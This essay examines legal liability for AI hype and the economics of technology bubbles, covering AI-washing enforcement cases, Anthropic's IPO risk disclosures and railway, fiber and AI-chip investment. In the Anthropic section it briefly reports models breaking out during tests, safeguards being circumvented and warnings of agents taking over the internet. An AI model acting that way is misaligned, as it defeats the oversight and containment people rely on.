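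Congress created a "safe harbor" in the Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995 to give extra protection to forward-looking statements, which include plans, projections and expected results. Before then, a company that published a forecast risked a lawsuit whenever its share price fell, so many preferred to publish none.

A company can use the safe harbor in two main ways. First, it can label a statement as forward-looking and add meaningful warnings about what might go wrong. A general remark that the future is uncertain is not enough, so the ordering company, for instance, might have to explain that its software struggles with unusual requests. Second, even without such warnings, the company is protected unless investors prove that the speaker actually knew the forecast was false or misleading. Several appeals courts treat these as alternatives, so good enough warnings can protect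 even a forecast the speaker did not believe.

The forecast of 80% by 2027 would therefore probably survive a shareholder lawsuit if a listed company made it with specific warnings, but the claim about today's orders would not, because it is not a forecast. Companies sometimes combine the two, as in "we already automate 60% and expect 80% by 2027", and a judge can then protect the forecast while still letting shareholders sue over the 60% figure.

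The safe harbor applies only to private lawsuits, so it does not stop criminal prosecutors or regulators such as the SEC. It also covers only companies that already file public reports, which excludes most start-ups.

Initial public offerings, in which a company first sells shares to the public, are also excluded from the 1995 act's protection. Investors can compare a listed company's new forecast with years of audited results and earlier forecasts, but a company going public has no such record. It also has an unusually strong reason to exaggerate, because it is about to sell its shares. Investors who buy them can sue over a material false statement in the offering documents without proving that the company intended to deceive. Judges may still excuse a forecast that came with specific warnings, but only under an older doctrine. This legal risk is one reason these documents rarely contain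 forecasts of revenue or profit.

### Systems that did not exist

Regulators have so far concentrated on false claims about the present. In March 2024, the SEC announced settlements with two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions (SEC, 2024). From 2019 to 2023, Delphia told the public that it used its clients' data to make its AI better at picking investments, but it could not do this. Global Predictions falsely called itself the "first regulated AI financial advisor". Neither firm admitted or denied the findings.

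In April 2025 the SEC and the Department of Justice charged Albert Saniger, the founder of the shopping app Nate. According to the SEC's complaint, as Nisli summarizes it, Saniger told investors that AI completed between 93% and 97% of the app's purchases without human help, but contract workers in the Philippines and elsewhere handled the vast majority. The complaint also alleges that engineers processed orders by hand during demonstrations for investors, so an investor who asked to see the product working would also have been deceived.

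| Company | Claim | What the authorities found or alleged | Money involved | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delphia | AI learned from clients' data to pick investments | It lacked this ability | $225,000 penalty | Settled, March 2024 |
| Global Predictions | First regulated AI financial adviser | The claim was false | $175,000 penalty | Settled, March 2024 |
| Nate | AI completed 93–97% of purchases | Workers completed most of them | Over $42 million raised | Founder charged, April 2025 |
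| PGI Global | AI traded currencies and crypto, with guaranteed returns | The platform did not exist | About $198 million raised | Founder sentenced to 20 years, February 2026 |
| BG Wealth Sharing and DSJ Exchange | AI trading, with returns of 60% a month | The platform was a sham | Over $130 million raised | SEC sued, October 2026 |

The newest cases resemble old-fashioned swindles more than exaggerated product claims. Romero (2026), in *SEC alleges fake hedge fund forged seals to steal $130M*, reports that BG Wealth Sharing and DSJ Exchange allegedly forged SEC certificates to reassure investors. They promised returns of 60% a month, which, compounded, would turn $1,000 into about $281,000 in a year. Another SEC lawsuit involves about $12.5 million from more than 300 investors (Romero, *Fake signals, frozen accounts*, 2026). The sellers allegedly impersonated financial advisers in WhatsApp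 groups and offered AI trading signals that did not exist.

Each of these cases depended on whether a system existed or did what its owners said it did, and none rested only on a sincere forecast that failed. Prosecutors therefore needed no new law for AI. The consequences varied widely. The founder of PGI Global, who took more than $57 million for personal expenses, went to prison, while Delphia paid less than a large AI company might pay one engineer in a year. Penalties can make honest claims more credible by discouraging lies, but one as small as Delphia's would hardly deter a founder hoping to raise $42 million.

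### Tesla's self-driving claims

A lawsuit by Tesla's shareholders shows how much harder it is to win a fraud case when the disputed claims are forecasts. The shareholders sued in 2023, saying that the company and Musk had exaggerated the abilities and safety of its self-driving software. In September 2024 a federal judge in California, Araceli Martínez-Olguín, dismissed the case. She treated statements about what the software would eventually do as protected forecasts, and found that the shareholders had not adequately shown the other statements to be false.

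The ruling did not establish that Musk's forecasts were reasonable. His forecasts could be legal even if they proved wrong, as his promise of a million robotaxis in 2020 did.

Car buyers have made more progress by suing over a claim about the present. From 2016, Tesla said that its new cars had all the hardware they needed for full self-driving. In August 2025 another judge in the same district, Rita Lin, allowed groups of California customers to sue together over this and related claims. She did not decide whether the claims were false. The customers sued under consumer law, where the safe harbor for forecasts does not apply. Engineers can also test whether a car's cameras and computer are good enough for full self-driving.

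### Counting the lawsuits

Shareholders often sue as a class, with a few of them representing everyone who bought the shares during a certain period. Cornerstone Research, a consulting firm that tracks these cases with Stanford Law School, counted 7 AI-related securities class actions in 2023, 15 in 2024 and 12 in the first half of 2025. AI cases made up about 7% of all federal and state securities class actions in 2024 and about 11% in the first half of 2025.

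These numbers are a poor guide to how common AI washing is. They count accusations, and judges dismiss many securities class actions before trial. The category also includes companies accused of hiding the harm AI was doing to their business, which is almost the opposite of overpromising. And because more companies now talk about AI, lawsuits would probably have increased even if the share of misleading claims had stayed the same.

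The SEC set up a unit for fraud involving new technologies in February 2025 and was still bringing AI cases in late 2026. But the law firm Debevoise & Plimpton describes federal regulators as less active overall under the current administration, and expects states, customers and competitors to bring more of the cases about exaggerated advertising.

### What Anthropic wrote for investors

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on October 26, lets readers compare a company's public statements about AI with what it says when investors can sue. The safe harbor does not cover the filing because it is for an initial public offering. SEC staff review such documents and can demand changes, but the prospectus cover states that the agency has not "passed upon the accuracy or adequacy of this prospectus".

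Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, puts the risk section of Anthropic's prospectus at 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's. The risks range from ordinary problems, such as losing staff or paying for computers that nobody uses, to a catastrophe too expensive for the whole insurance industry to cover.

Amodei has often discussed the same subjects in essays and interviews. In October 2024, he wrote in "Machines of Loving Grace" that powerful AI might achieve 50 to 100 years of progress in biology within 5 to 10 years. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, recalls Amodei's estimate of the chance that AI will destroy humanity. Ortutay (2026), in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*, recalls Amodei's September warning about AI agents. The longest extracts from the prospectus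 are in ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026).

| Subject | Amodei in public | Anthropic in the prospectus |
|---|---|---|
| Human extinction | A 10% to 25% chance | "Concerns have been raised" that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks" |
| AI agents out of control | Within 6 to 12 months, AI could lead a swarm of agents able to take over the internet | AI systems could "take harmful actions independently and at scale" |
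| Medicine | 50 to 100 years of progress in biology within 5 to 10 years | AI could "bring cures for major diseases within reach" |

Amodei gave numbers and dates, while these passages of the prospectus give neither. The tone is different too. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei wrote of making a "battle plan" against the risks of AI and said that people must face them "squarely and without illusions". In the prospectus, Anthropic attributes the fear of extinction to unnamed people "within our organization" and elsewhere. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) objects that the company mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, and that it plays down the danger "quite a lot".

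The softer wording does not prove that Anthropic's leaders privately doubt what Amodei says in public. Nobody can measure the chance of human extinction, so a lawyer would have good reason to keep a personal estimate out of a document that investors can sue over. The prospectus is also a statement by the whole company, whose directors may disagree with its chief executive.

The newsletter The State of AI is only partly right to argue that Anthropic risked little by talking about existential risk until it had to do so under legal liability. Liability makes it risky to hide a known danger, but a company has little to fear from adding one more warning about something that might happen. A long list of warnings even protects it, because investors who lose money will find it harder to claim they weren't warned. The length of Anthropic's list is therefore weak evidence of how worried the company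 is.

Anthropic's admissions about the past are more informative. It told investors about break-ins by its models during tests, and admitted that people or models had already got around some of its safeguards. A federal appeals court ruled against Facebook in 2023, holding that a company can mislead investors by describing a risk as hypothetical when the harm has already happened. So a company that knows about such incidents has a strong legal reason to disclose them.

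The same pressure may explain a new warning that Anthropic added on November 2. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the company's internal estimates suggested it might "imminently" meet its own definition of "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI". The warning is more specific than most of what executives say about AI improving itself, and it refers to evidence that outsiders had not seen.

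Anthropic still made sweeping promises despite the risk of liability. It told investors that it believed AI "will rapidly transform every sector of the global economy", with more impact than electricity or the internet. Like "AI will transform medicine", this is an opinion with no date, and it would be very hard to sue over even without the safe harbor.

Despite the warnings, Anthropic sold 980 million shares at $83 each, raising $81.3 billion, and the price closed 17% higher on the first day of trading, according to Direct Message News' *Anthropic's prospectus warns of "existential risks to humanity"* (2026). The sale doesn't show whether the warnings attracted anyone, because buyers also knew that the company's revenue had grown about twelvefold in a year. Anthropic's executives can now make forecasts on earnings calls with the protection they lacked in the prospectus.

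### Private pitches and distant futures

Most AI start-ups never publish a prospectus. Under an exemption called Regulation D, a company can raise money from wealthy individuals and professional investors while filing little more than a short notice. Lying to them is still illegal, but nobody at the SEC routinely reads the pitch. Nisli points out that the agency's regular examinations also miss most of these companies, so a fraud can continue until an investor or employee complains. In Nate's case, a news report exposed the claims in June 2022, and the charges came almost three years later.

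There are good reasons not to review every private pitch. Reviewing them would cost a lot and delay honest companies that may have only a few months' money left. Professional investors can also ask for a company's records, hire engineers to inspect its software, and spread their money among many start-ups, and those who do none of this have chosen to take the risk.

This argument is weaker when other people bear the loss. Venture capitalists often invest on behalf of pension funds, whose members never saw the pitch. Fraud also hurts honest competitors. If an investor gives $42 million to a company that fakes its automation, a company with real but less impressive software may get nothing. A cheaper remedy would be to require start-ups that advertise a performance figure to keep the records behind it. Regulators would need to read them only if somebody complained.

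Claims about the distant future are even harder to challenge. A promise of AGI may be too vague to count as a material statement, and a more precise one may qualify for the safe harbor. Investors could still try to show that an executive never believed the promise, but the evidence would be in internal emails and budgets. Under the 1995 act, investors usually can't demand those documents until a judge has decided that the case can go ahead, so they first need good evidence from other sources.

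The deadline for suing also favors the speaker. Investors generally have at most five years after a misleading statement to sue under Rule 10b-5. If an executive promises in 2026 that superintelligence will arrive by 2035, the deadline passes in 2031, four years before anyone can say the promise failed.

Removing these protections would be risky. Executives might stop sharing their expectations with the public, while large investors could still learn them in private. Judges and juries would also have to decide whether a forecast about AI was reasonable, often after it had failed, when almost any forecast looks foolish. Experts would not necessarily help them. If an executive had promised investors in 2022 that AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, superforecasters could have testified that the promise was absurd, even though it would have proved correct.

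## Do exaggerated promises do more good than harm?

An exaggerated promise can cost investors their savings even if no court would punish it. Some economists and investors think society still benefits overall. They point to railways and the internet, where people who believed exaggerated forecasts lost a great deal of money but paid for infrastructure that everyone else could use.

### The defense of bubbles

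In a bubble, investors push the price of an asset above what its future profits can justify, and the price then falls. The case for tolerating bubbles starts with the fact that inventors pay for a new technology but share its benefits with customers and imitators. The economist William Nordhaus estimated in 2004 that American innovators had kept only about 2% of the value of their innovations since 1948. Investors who care only about profit will therefore turn down some projects that are worth doing.

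Suppose a communications network would cost $100 million and be worth $500 million to society, but its owners could collect only $80 million of that. Investors with an accurate forecast would refuse to build it. If they believe an exaggerated forecast that they will collect $120 million, they build it and lose $20 million, while everyone else gains $420 million. But ten groups of investors might believe the same forecast and build ten such networks side by side. Together they would spend $1 billion on something still worth about $500 million, because most of the copies would add little value.

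Carlota Perez argued in *Technological Revolutions and Financial Capital* that golden ages tend to follow bubbles. In Thompson's summary (*Yes, AI Is a Bubble. There Is No Question*, 2026), speculators overbuild, the bubble pops, and companies then spend years learning to use the technology, which brings broad and steady growth. William Janeway, a venture capitalist and economist, argued in *Doing Capitalism in the Innovation Economy* (2012) that governments and speculators pay for experiments that investors looking for an ordinary return would refuse, and that a lot of waste is unavoidable.

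Byrne Hobart and Tobias Huber put more weight on coordination, one of van Lente's three functions of a promise. In *Boom* (2024) they argue that shared and even excessive optimism gets many people to work on complementary parts of a technology at the same time. They distinguish these bubbles from ones like the housing boom of the 2000s, in which people mostly bet that existing trends would continue. Their examples include the Apollo program, which is a bubble only in a very loose sense, since taxpayers funded it and no investors bought overpriced shares. If anything, Apollo suggests that a government can coordinate a huge project without misleading investors.

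The historical pattern also has a selection problem. Many technologies that changed the world had bubbles, but studying only those technologies can't show whether the bubbles helped. In *Bubbles and Crashes*, Goldfarb and Kirsch studied 58 major innovations from 1850 to 1970, including ones that never attracted speculators. They found no speculation in insulin, though it saved many children's lives, and no boom and bust in the laser or polyester, so important technologies can evidently develop without bubbles. However, none of these three needed an expensive network, such as a railway, before it was useful, so the defense of bubbles may still hold for technologies that do.

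### British railways

Britain had several railway manias, with different results for investors. In the 1830s share prices rose, crashed and recovered, and investors earned better returns than the rest of the market. Railway investors in the 1840s did not beat the market. An index of railway shares fell from 167.9 in mid-1845 to 60.5 at the end of 1849, so £100 of shares shrank to £36. Charlotte Brontë, who lost heavily, wrote that many people had been deprived "almost of their daily bread".

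In 1845 Britain's existing railways had cost about £35,000 a mile to build and took in about £3,470 a mile each year, a return of nearly 10% before running expenses. New lines could match that return only if they were as busy as the old ones. Odlyzko (2010) argues in *Collective hallucinations and inefficient markets* that investors ignored trustworthy figures showing that demand would fall short.

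Not all historians agree that railway share prices were irrational. Campbell compared railway shares with others in every week of the period and found that dividends, growth and risk explained the differences in price, with no special premium for railways. But this comparison shows only that investors priced railways consistently with other shares. If investors expected too much growth from all of them, prices would look consistent and still be too high.

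Estimates of how much Britain spent on railways during the 1840s mania also vary. Odlyzko puts the capital investment at 15 to 20% of a year's national output, while a total of £200 million would be about 40%. Either amount was enormous, and Britain got a national railway network for it. The companies never built about a third of the lines Parliament had authorized, which limited the waste.

American investors overbuilt railroads even more. The investor Paul Kedrosky told Thompson that owners eventually abandoned roughly half of the track laid at the peak of construction in the mid-19th century, and that the buildup led to a series of financial crashes. Yet by 1900 railroads made up about 62% of the value of the American stock market. Kedrosky thinks railroads were both a good idea and a bubble, and that AI is too.

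### Fiber-optic cable

In the late 1990s, American telecommunications companies spent about $150 billion on new networks, roughly 1.5% of a year's national output. They expected internet traffic to grow even faster than it did, and several laid cable along the same routes. Global Crossing, which built an international network, went bankrupt in January 2002 with debts of about $12 billion. A Singaporean company later bought 61.5% of the business for $250 million.

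The cable's new owners had paid so little for it that they could make money at prices that would have ruined the old ones. Much of the cable lay unused for years, but it didn't wear out, and engineers could increase its capacity by replacing the equipment at each end. Cheap capacity later helped companies offer online video and cloud computing. This is the best modern example for defenders of bubbles, though nobody can say how much later companies would have laid the same cable if they had added it only as demand grew.

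### What AI chips would leave behind

In *What Kind of Bubble is AI?* (2023), the writer Cory Doctorow divides technology bubbles into those that leave something behind and those that leave nothing, and adds that it can be hard to tell which kind you are in until it pops. As for the money at stake, Thompson cites a forecast that private spending on AI would exceed $700 billion in 2026, about 2% of American output.

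A lot of that money buys chips, which age much faster than track or cable. Nvidia's Jensen Huang told analysts in August 2025 that a one-gigawatt data center cost $50 billion to $60 billion, and that about $35 billion of that went to Nvidia. Technology companies generally assume their servers will last five or six years. At the start of 2025, Amazon cut its estimate for some of its servers from six years to five, citing the pace of AI development, while Meta raised its estimate to five and a half.

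If a crash left equipment idle for three years, a cable with a useful life of 25 years would still have 88% of that life left, but a chip with a life of five years would have only 40%. The chip might be worth even less in practice, because newer chips do more work with the same electricity, and an old chip eventually costs more to run than its output is worth.

Power stations, grid connections and buildings, like those planned for OpenAI's campus in Ohio, outlast a data center's chips and could serve other customers for decades. If a crash left chips idle, they would be cheap to rent for a few years, which would help university researchers who cannot afford them now. The spending has also already paid for knowledge that would survive a crash, such as training methods, published proofs and models that anyone can download. In Knowledge at Wharton, Lynn Wu, who studies information technology,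 similarly defends today's frenzy as groundwork for later advances in many industries.

AI investment probably leaves behind less useful equipment per dollar than fiber investment did. Whether it leaves less value overall depends on how much the resulting knowledge is worth, which is much harder to measure than miles of cable.

### Who pays

Critics of bubbles object first that the money could have done more good elsewhere. At its peak, British railway construction took 7% of national output, or half of all investment, according to FocusEconomics' *Railway Mania*. Spending on that scale almost certainly displaced some other projects. The fall in venture capital for companies outside AI since 2021 may be a smaller modern example. But critics also have to show that the displaced projects were better, and investors might otherwise have bought other overpriced shares.

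The losses are easier to document than the benefits. An index of 400 dot-com shares rose tenfold from the end of 1997 to March 2000, then lost 80% in nine months. Someone who bought at the start still doubled their money, while someone who bought at the peak was left with a fifth of theirs. The defense of bubbles therefore depends on late investors paying, usually unknowingly, for something that benefits other people. A tax could raise the same money more fairly, though legislators might not agree to one.

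When a company fails, its workers can lose their savings as well as their jobs. Many employees of Global Crossing held its shares in their retirement accounts, so their savings collapsed along with the company. Few people can spread their careers among many companies the way a fund manager spreads money.

Borrowing can spread the losses from a failed data center beyond its shareholders. If a bank or pension fund lent the money, people who never chose to bet on AI lose too. In Penn Today, the finance professor Itay Goldstein warns that an AI downturn could combine with trouble in private credit (loans made by funds instead of banks) to create a "perfect storm". The London Institute for Mathematical Sciences' *AI's double bubble trouble* reports that Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, dismisses the idea that today's financially strong AI companies will overbuild and go bust as Global Crossing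 did. He says of AI investors, "These people are not stupid". Kedrosky counters that a property developer may sensibly sign a lease with a rich technology company, and a lender may sensibly finance it, while together they build far more than anyone needs.

A crash can also set back the technology itself. In the first five months of 1882, British electrical companies registered £9 million of capital for electric lighting. In May, one leading company's shares lost £600,000 in value in three days. Goldfarb and Kirsch write that Parliament, encouraged by gas companies, then passed a law that slowed the adoption of electric lighting, and that London stayed dark well into the 1890s while Paris and New York lit their streets. Britain similarly lost confidence in AI research after Lighthill's report. These examples show that disappointment can slow a useful technology, but not that it usually does.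 The internet, for instance, kept growing after the dot-com crash of 2000.

Defenders of exaggerated promises can show that inventors keep little of the value they create and that rails and cables outlasted their first owners. Critics can show that late investors lost heavily and that much of the construction was redundant. Neither side can add up the gains and losses, because that would require observing the same country without the bubble.

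The closest such comparison is the electric light in Cleveland, Ohio, where the inventor Charles Brush demonstrated it in 1879. Rich local businessmen, who knew Brush or relied on people who did, financed his company and several others. Hardly anyone traded the shares, so backers had to care about long-term profits. Cleveland built its electrical industry without a bubble, using the same lighting system that was attracting speculators in London. One city is weak evidence, but it suggests that patient investors can sometimes provide the money a new technology needs.

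### Four conditions for a bubble

London and Cleveland differed mainly in who could buy shares. Goldfarb and Kirsch use the contrast to introduce four conditions that make a bubble more likely: uncertainty about who will profit, companies whose fortunes depend on the technology, a persuasive story, and inexperienced investors. They developed the model on their 58 innovations and then tried it on 30 more recent technologies, including the internet and laparoscopic surgery. They don't claim that the conditions guarantee a bubble, and some of the original 58 met them without producing one.

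The model is partly circular because two of its four causes are also part of its definition of a bubble. Goldfarb and Kirsch call a rise and fall in prices a "boom and bust", and call it a bubble only if new investors flooded in and a clear story accompanied it. Campbell and Turner, in *Dispelling the Myth of the Naive Investor during the British Railway Mania*, went through investor records and found very few such investors, so this famous technology mania might not count as a bubble. The four conditions are more useful as warning signs of a boom and bust, whether or not it counts as a bubble.

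AI clearly meets the condition of uncertainty, which is that investors can be sure a new technology will matter without knowing which companies will make money from it. In the 1920s nobody knew whether radio's profits would come from broadcasting, selling sets or making transmitters, so investors could find a story to support investing in each. The telephone was different, because the Supreme Court upheld Alexander Graham Bell's patents and most rivals lost their chance. No company has a patent like that on AI. As of late 2026, the profits could go to companies that develop models, own data centers, make chips or use AI in their own businesses.

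Investors can speculate on a technology only if they can buy shares in companies whose value depends on it. For years, most AI spending came from companies such as Google and Microsoft, which also had large older businesses. Nvidia came closer to depending on AI as data centers grew to provide almost all of its revenue. Then SpaceX, which had bought Musk's xAI in February, sold shares to the public on June 12, 2026, and Anthropic followed in November. In *SpaceX's Record IPO Tests the Limits of Narrative Driven Valuation* (Robert H. Smith School of Business, 2026), Kirsch described SpaceX as the first new AI lab whose shares the public could buy. AI only partly met the condition for speculation a year earlier, but now meets it fully.

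A persuasive story needs a hero and an event that catches everyone's attention. Charles Lindbergh's 1927 flight across the Atlantic had both, and 127 share offerings by aviation companies followed. ChatGPT's release did something similar for AI. Goldfarb and Kirsch think Musk fits the role of hero better than anyone since Edison.

SpaceX's offering also shows how much investors will pay for a promise. The offer price of $135 valued the company at about $1.77 trillion. The research firm Morningstar valued its rocket and satellite-internet businesses at about $780 billion, which left roughly $1 trillion for AI. The AI business had revenue of $818 million in the first quarter and an operating loss of $2.47 billion, so investors were paying about 300 times its annual revenue. They were betting largely on data centers in orbit, which SpaceX is supposed to start deploying by 2028. Goldfarb expects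 the date to slip and Musk to move on to another promise before anyone can call this one a failure. That would fit Musk's past behavior, but investors can at least check whether SpaceX meets the 2028 date.

**Inexperienced investors.** During the dot-com boom, customers of the online broker E\*Trade were over seven times as likely to trade with borrowed money as customers of the traditional broker Merrill Lynch. Professionals were often new too. Venture capitalists with less than five years' experience made 10% of venture investments in the early 1990s and 40% by 2000.

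The evidence on whether inexperienced investors are funding AI is mixed. Before SpaceX's offering, ION Analytics expected individual investors to take 30% to 40% of it, or up to $30 billion. *SpaceX slips below IPO price as UK investors' £271m bet turns sour* (Young, 2026) reports that British individuals invested £271 million and had paper losses by mid-July, when the price first fell below $135. The investor Jim Chanos told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that he was seeing more speculation by people "who only know markets that generally go up". But individual investors aren't necessarily novices, and much of the money for data centers comes from the world's richest technology companies, which have plenty of experience with computing but none with selling superintelligence.

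### The market in late 2026

AI therefore meets three of the conditions and probably part of the fourth. This is a reason for caution, but it isn't enough to predict what will happen. Recent financial results give investors evidence for both optimism and pessimism.

| Measure | Latest figure | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's quarterly revenue | $115.8 billion | Doubled in a year |
| Nvidia's quarterly net income | $65.3 billion | |
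| OpenAI's third-quarter revenue | $10 billion | Almost tripled in a year |
| OpenAI's third-quarter adjusted operating loss | $10.9 billion | |
| OpenAI's annualized revenue, end of November | About $50 billion | Roughly flat for two months |
| Nasdaq Composite, December 4 | 24,187 | About 12% below its October record |
| PHLX index of chip shares | | Lost a quarter of its value in October and November |

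In the quarters reported, OpenAI spent about $2.09 for every dollar it took in (The Next Web, *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*, 2026), while Nvidia kept 56 cents of every dollar as profit (Xinhua, *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth*, 2026). Suppliers also did well in the dot-com boom. Goldfarb and Kirsch compare companies such as Cisco, which made network equipment, to the people who sold tools to gold miners. Cisco's good years ended when its customers ran out of money, so Nvidia's profits are strong evidence of current demand but weaker evidence that its customers' spending will pay off.

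Thompson had been certain that AI was a bubble because he thought spending was growing faster than revenue could. He became less sure in March 2026, after Anthropic's revenue doubled in two months and OpenAI was reportedly adding a billion dollars of annualized revenue a week. OpenAI's more recent figures weaken this reason for doubting a bubble. Its annualized revenue hardly changed in October and November, according to Fortune's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (2026), though two months at one company is a short record.

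Professional investors have become warier too. In Bank of America's November survey of fund managers, a record net 38% said that companies were overinvesting in AI, according to Stringham's *Investor skepticism won't end the AI era. It will fix it* (2026). The net figure is the share who see too much investment minus the share who see too little. More than half expected at least one of the largest data center companies to announce a spending cut within six months. The share who named an AI bubble as the biggest risk to the world economy rose from 23% to 34% in a month, according to Kommersant's *Bank of America* (2026).

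The survey covered 169 managers responsible for $461 billion and ran from November 6 to 12, according to the Chinese financial site Eastmoney (2026). It began the day after the Nasdaq fell 5.5%, so some managers may have been reacting to prices rather than to anything they had learned about AI. *Fund Managers Cut Their Tech Overweight by the Most Since 2006* (2026) reports that the proportion of managers holding more technology shares than usual still exceeded the proportion holding less by 12 percentage points, down from 37 in October, and that only 3% expected a recession. Managers were most worried about debt, and 38% thought a credit crisis would probably start with the bonds of large data center companies. This result is separate from the headline number, which happens to be the same.

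### Prices and technology

The fall in AI shares is poor evidence about AI itself, because a share price depends on how much profit investors expect, how soon they expect it and what return they demand for waiting. A share that will pay $10 a year forever is worth $200 to investors who want a 5% return. If interest rates rise and they want 6%, it is worth only $167, although nothing about the company has changed. In early November investors were worried about financing and about whether the Democrats' midterm victory would slow data center construction, according to Reuters' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year* (2026). Neither worry was about what AI can do. SpaceX's shares fell below their offer price again on November 20, and Moadel (2026), in *SpaceX Falls 5%, Breaks Below IPO Price as Lenders Reportedly Balk*, connects the fall with lenders who reportedly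 did not want the chips securing their loans to go into orbit.

Falling share prices can reflect problems with a technology, for example when customers stop renewing their contracts. But it takes separate evidence to establish why prices fell. Chip shares were falling in the same weeks that AI was proving famous theorems and Nvidia was reporting record sales.

Investors can lose money on AI even if the technology does everything its promoters promised. Suppose AI saves its users $500 billion a year, as promised, and investors expect the companies that sell it to keep $100 billion of that as profit. If investors require a 5% annual return, they will value those companies at $2 trillion. If competition then forces prices down until the sellers keep only $20 billion a year, the companies are worth $400 billion. Investors who bought at the earlier valuation have lost 80% of their money, while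 users gain the other $80 billion a year through lower prices.

Investors can be right about a technology and still lose money, as happened with eToys, an online toy shop. In February 2000 they valued it at $7.7 billion, about a third more than Toys "R" Us, although Toys "R" Us took in as much in one day as eToys had in the whole of 1999. They expected people to start buying toys online soon. People did, but eToys closed in March 2001, with its shares at nine cents, and Amazon and Walmart got much of the business. Toys "R" Us eventually went bankrupt too. Investors who bought the whole Nasdaq index at its peak in March 2000 were also right about the internet, but after inflation they didn't get their money back until January 2018.
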